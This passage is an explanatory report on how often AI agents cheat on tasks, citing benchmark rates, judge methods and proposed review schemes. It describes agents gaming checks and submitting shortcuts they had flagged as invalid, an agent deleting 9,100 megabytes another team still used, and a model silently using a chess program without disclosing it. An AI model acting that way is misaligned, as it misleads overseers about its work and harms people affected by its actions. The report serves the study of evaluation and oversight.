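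Two model judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%, partly because it often recorded no experiments. In most of the runs that both judges classified as reward hacking, the agent had named the shortcut or questioned its validity before submitting the result. Six of the seven agents did this in at least 88% of such runs.

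Telling the agents not to use such shortcuts helped only a little, reducing the average rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, but four of the other models showed no significant change. In another test, Prasad and colleagues asked agents to assess whether each experiment was valid as they recorded it. The rate was 56.3% with this step and 55.6% without it.

Not all of this was deliberate cheating. The judges had to count a solution as reward hacking if it did much worse on the hidden data, even if ordinary optimisation had produced it. Agents without the added rule were mainly told to get the best score, and looking up a known device is a reasonable method if future data will come from the same devices. The 54.0% is harder to excuse, because those agents had been explicitly warned about such overlaps.

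The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often newer agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports more cheating rates from the tracker, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

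Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. A program that measured only free space would have recorded a success. The agent could not have altered this external check, but the check would have been too narrow, like the count of sign-ups that ignored whether people had verified their email addresses.

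The tracker and BAITBENCH use different tasks and different definitions of cheating, so the lower rates in the tracker do not show how much models have improved. Small differences between the best models are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's estimated rate is 4.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%. Still, the models' rates differed greatly on the same scenarios, so the amount of gaming depends on the model as well as on the check. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's own capability tests.

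Vague wording can also cause trouble when success is checked externally. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra was told it was being tested on "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess program in all 20 games and never mentioned this in its final output. Hoang argued that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. When the instructions defined ability as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the chess program in none of five games. The result of a chess game is easy to check, but the original wording didn't make clear what a win was supposed to show. BAITBENCH's explicit rule had a much smaller effect, so clear instructions don't reliably solve the problem.

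Hidden data revealed the problem in BAITBENCH because the agents could not optimise for it. A hidden test gradually becomes less reliable if the agent keeps receiving its results, since each result helps the agent fit that test. When an agent invents its own tasks, people also can't prepare hidden tests in advance, because they don't know what the tasks will be. They could instead inspect a random sample of the finished tasks and judge both whether the agent succeeded and whether each task was worth doing. Basing the agent's reward on both judgements would remove the advantage that trivial tasks have even when success is checked perfectly.
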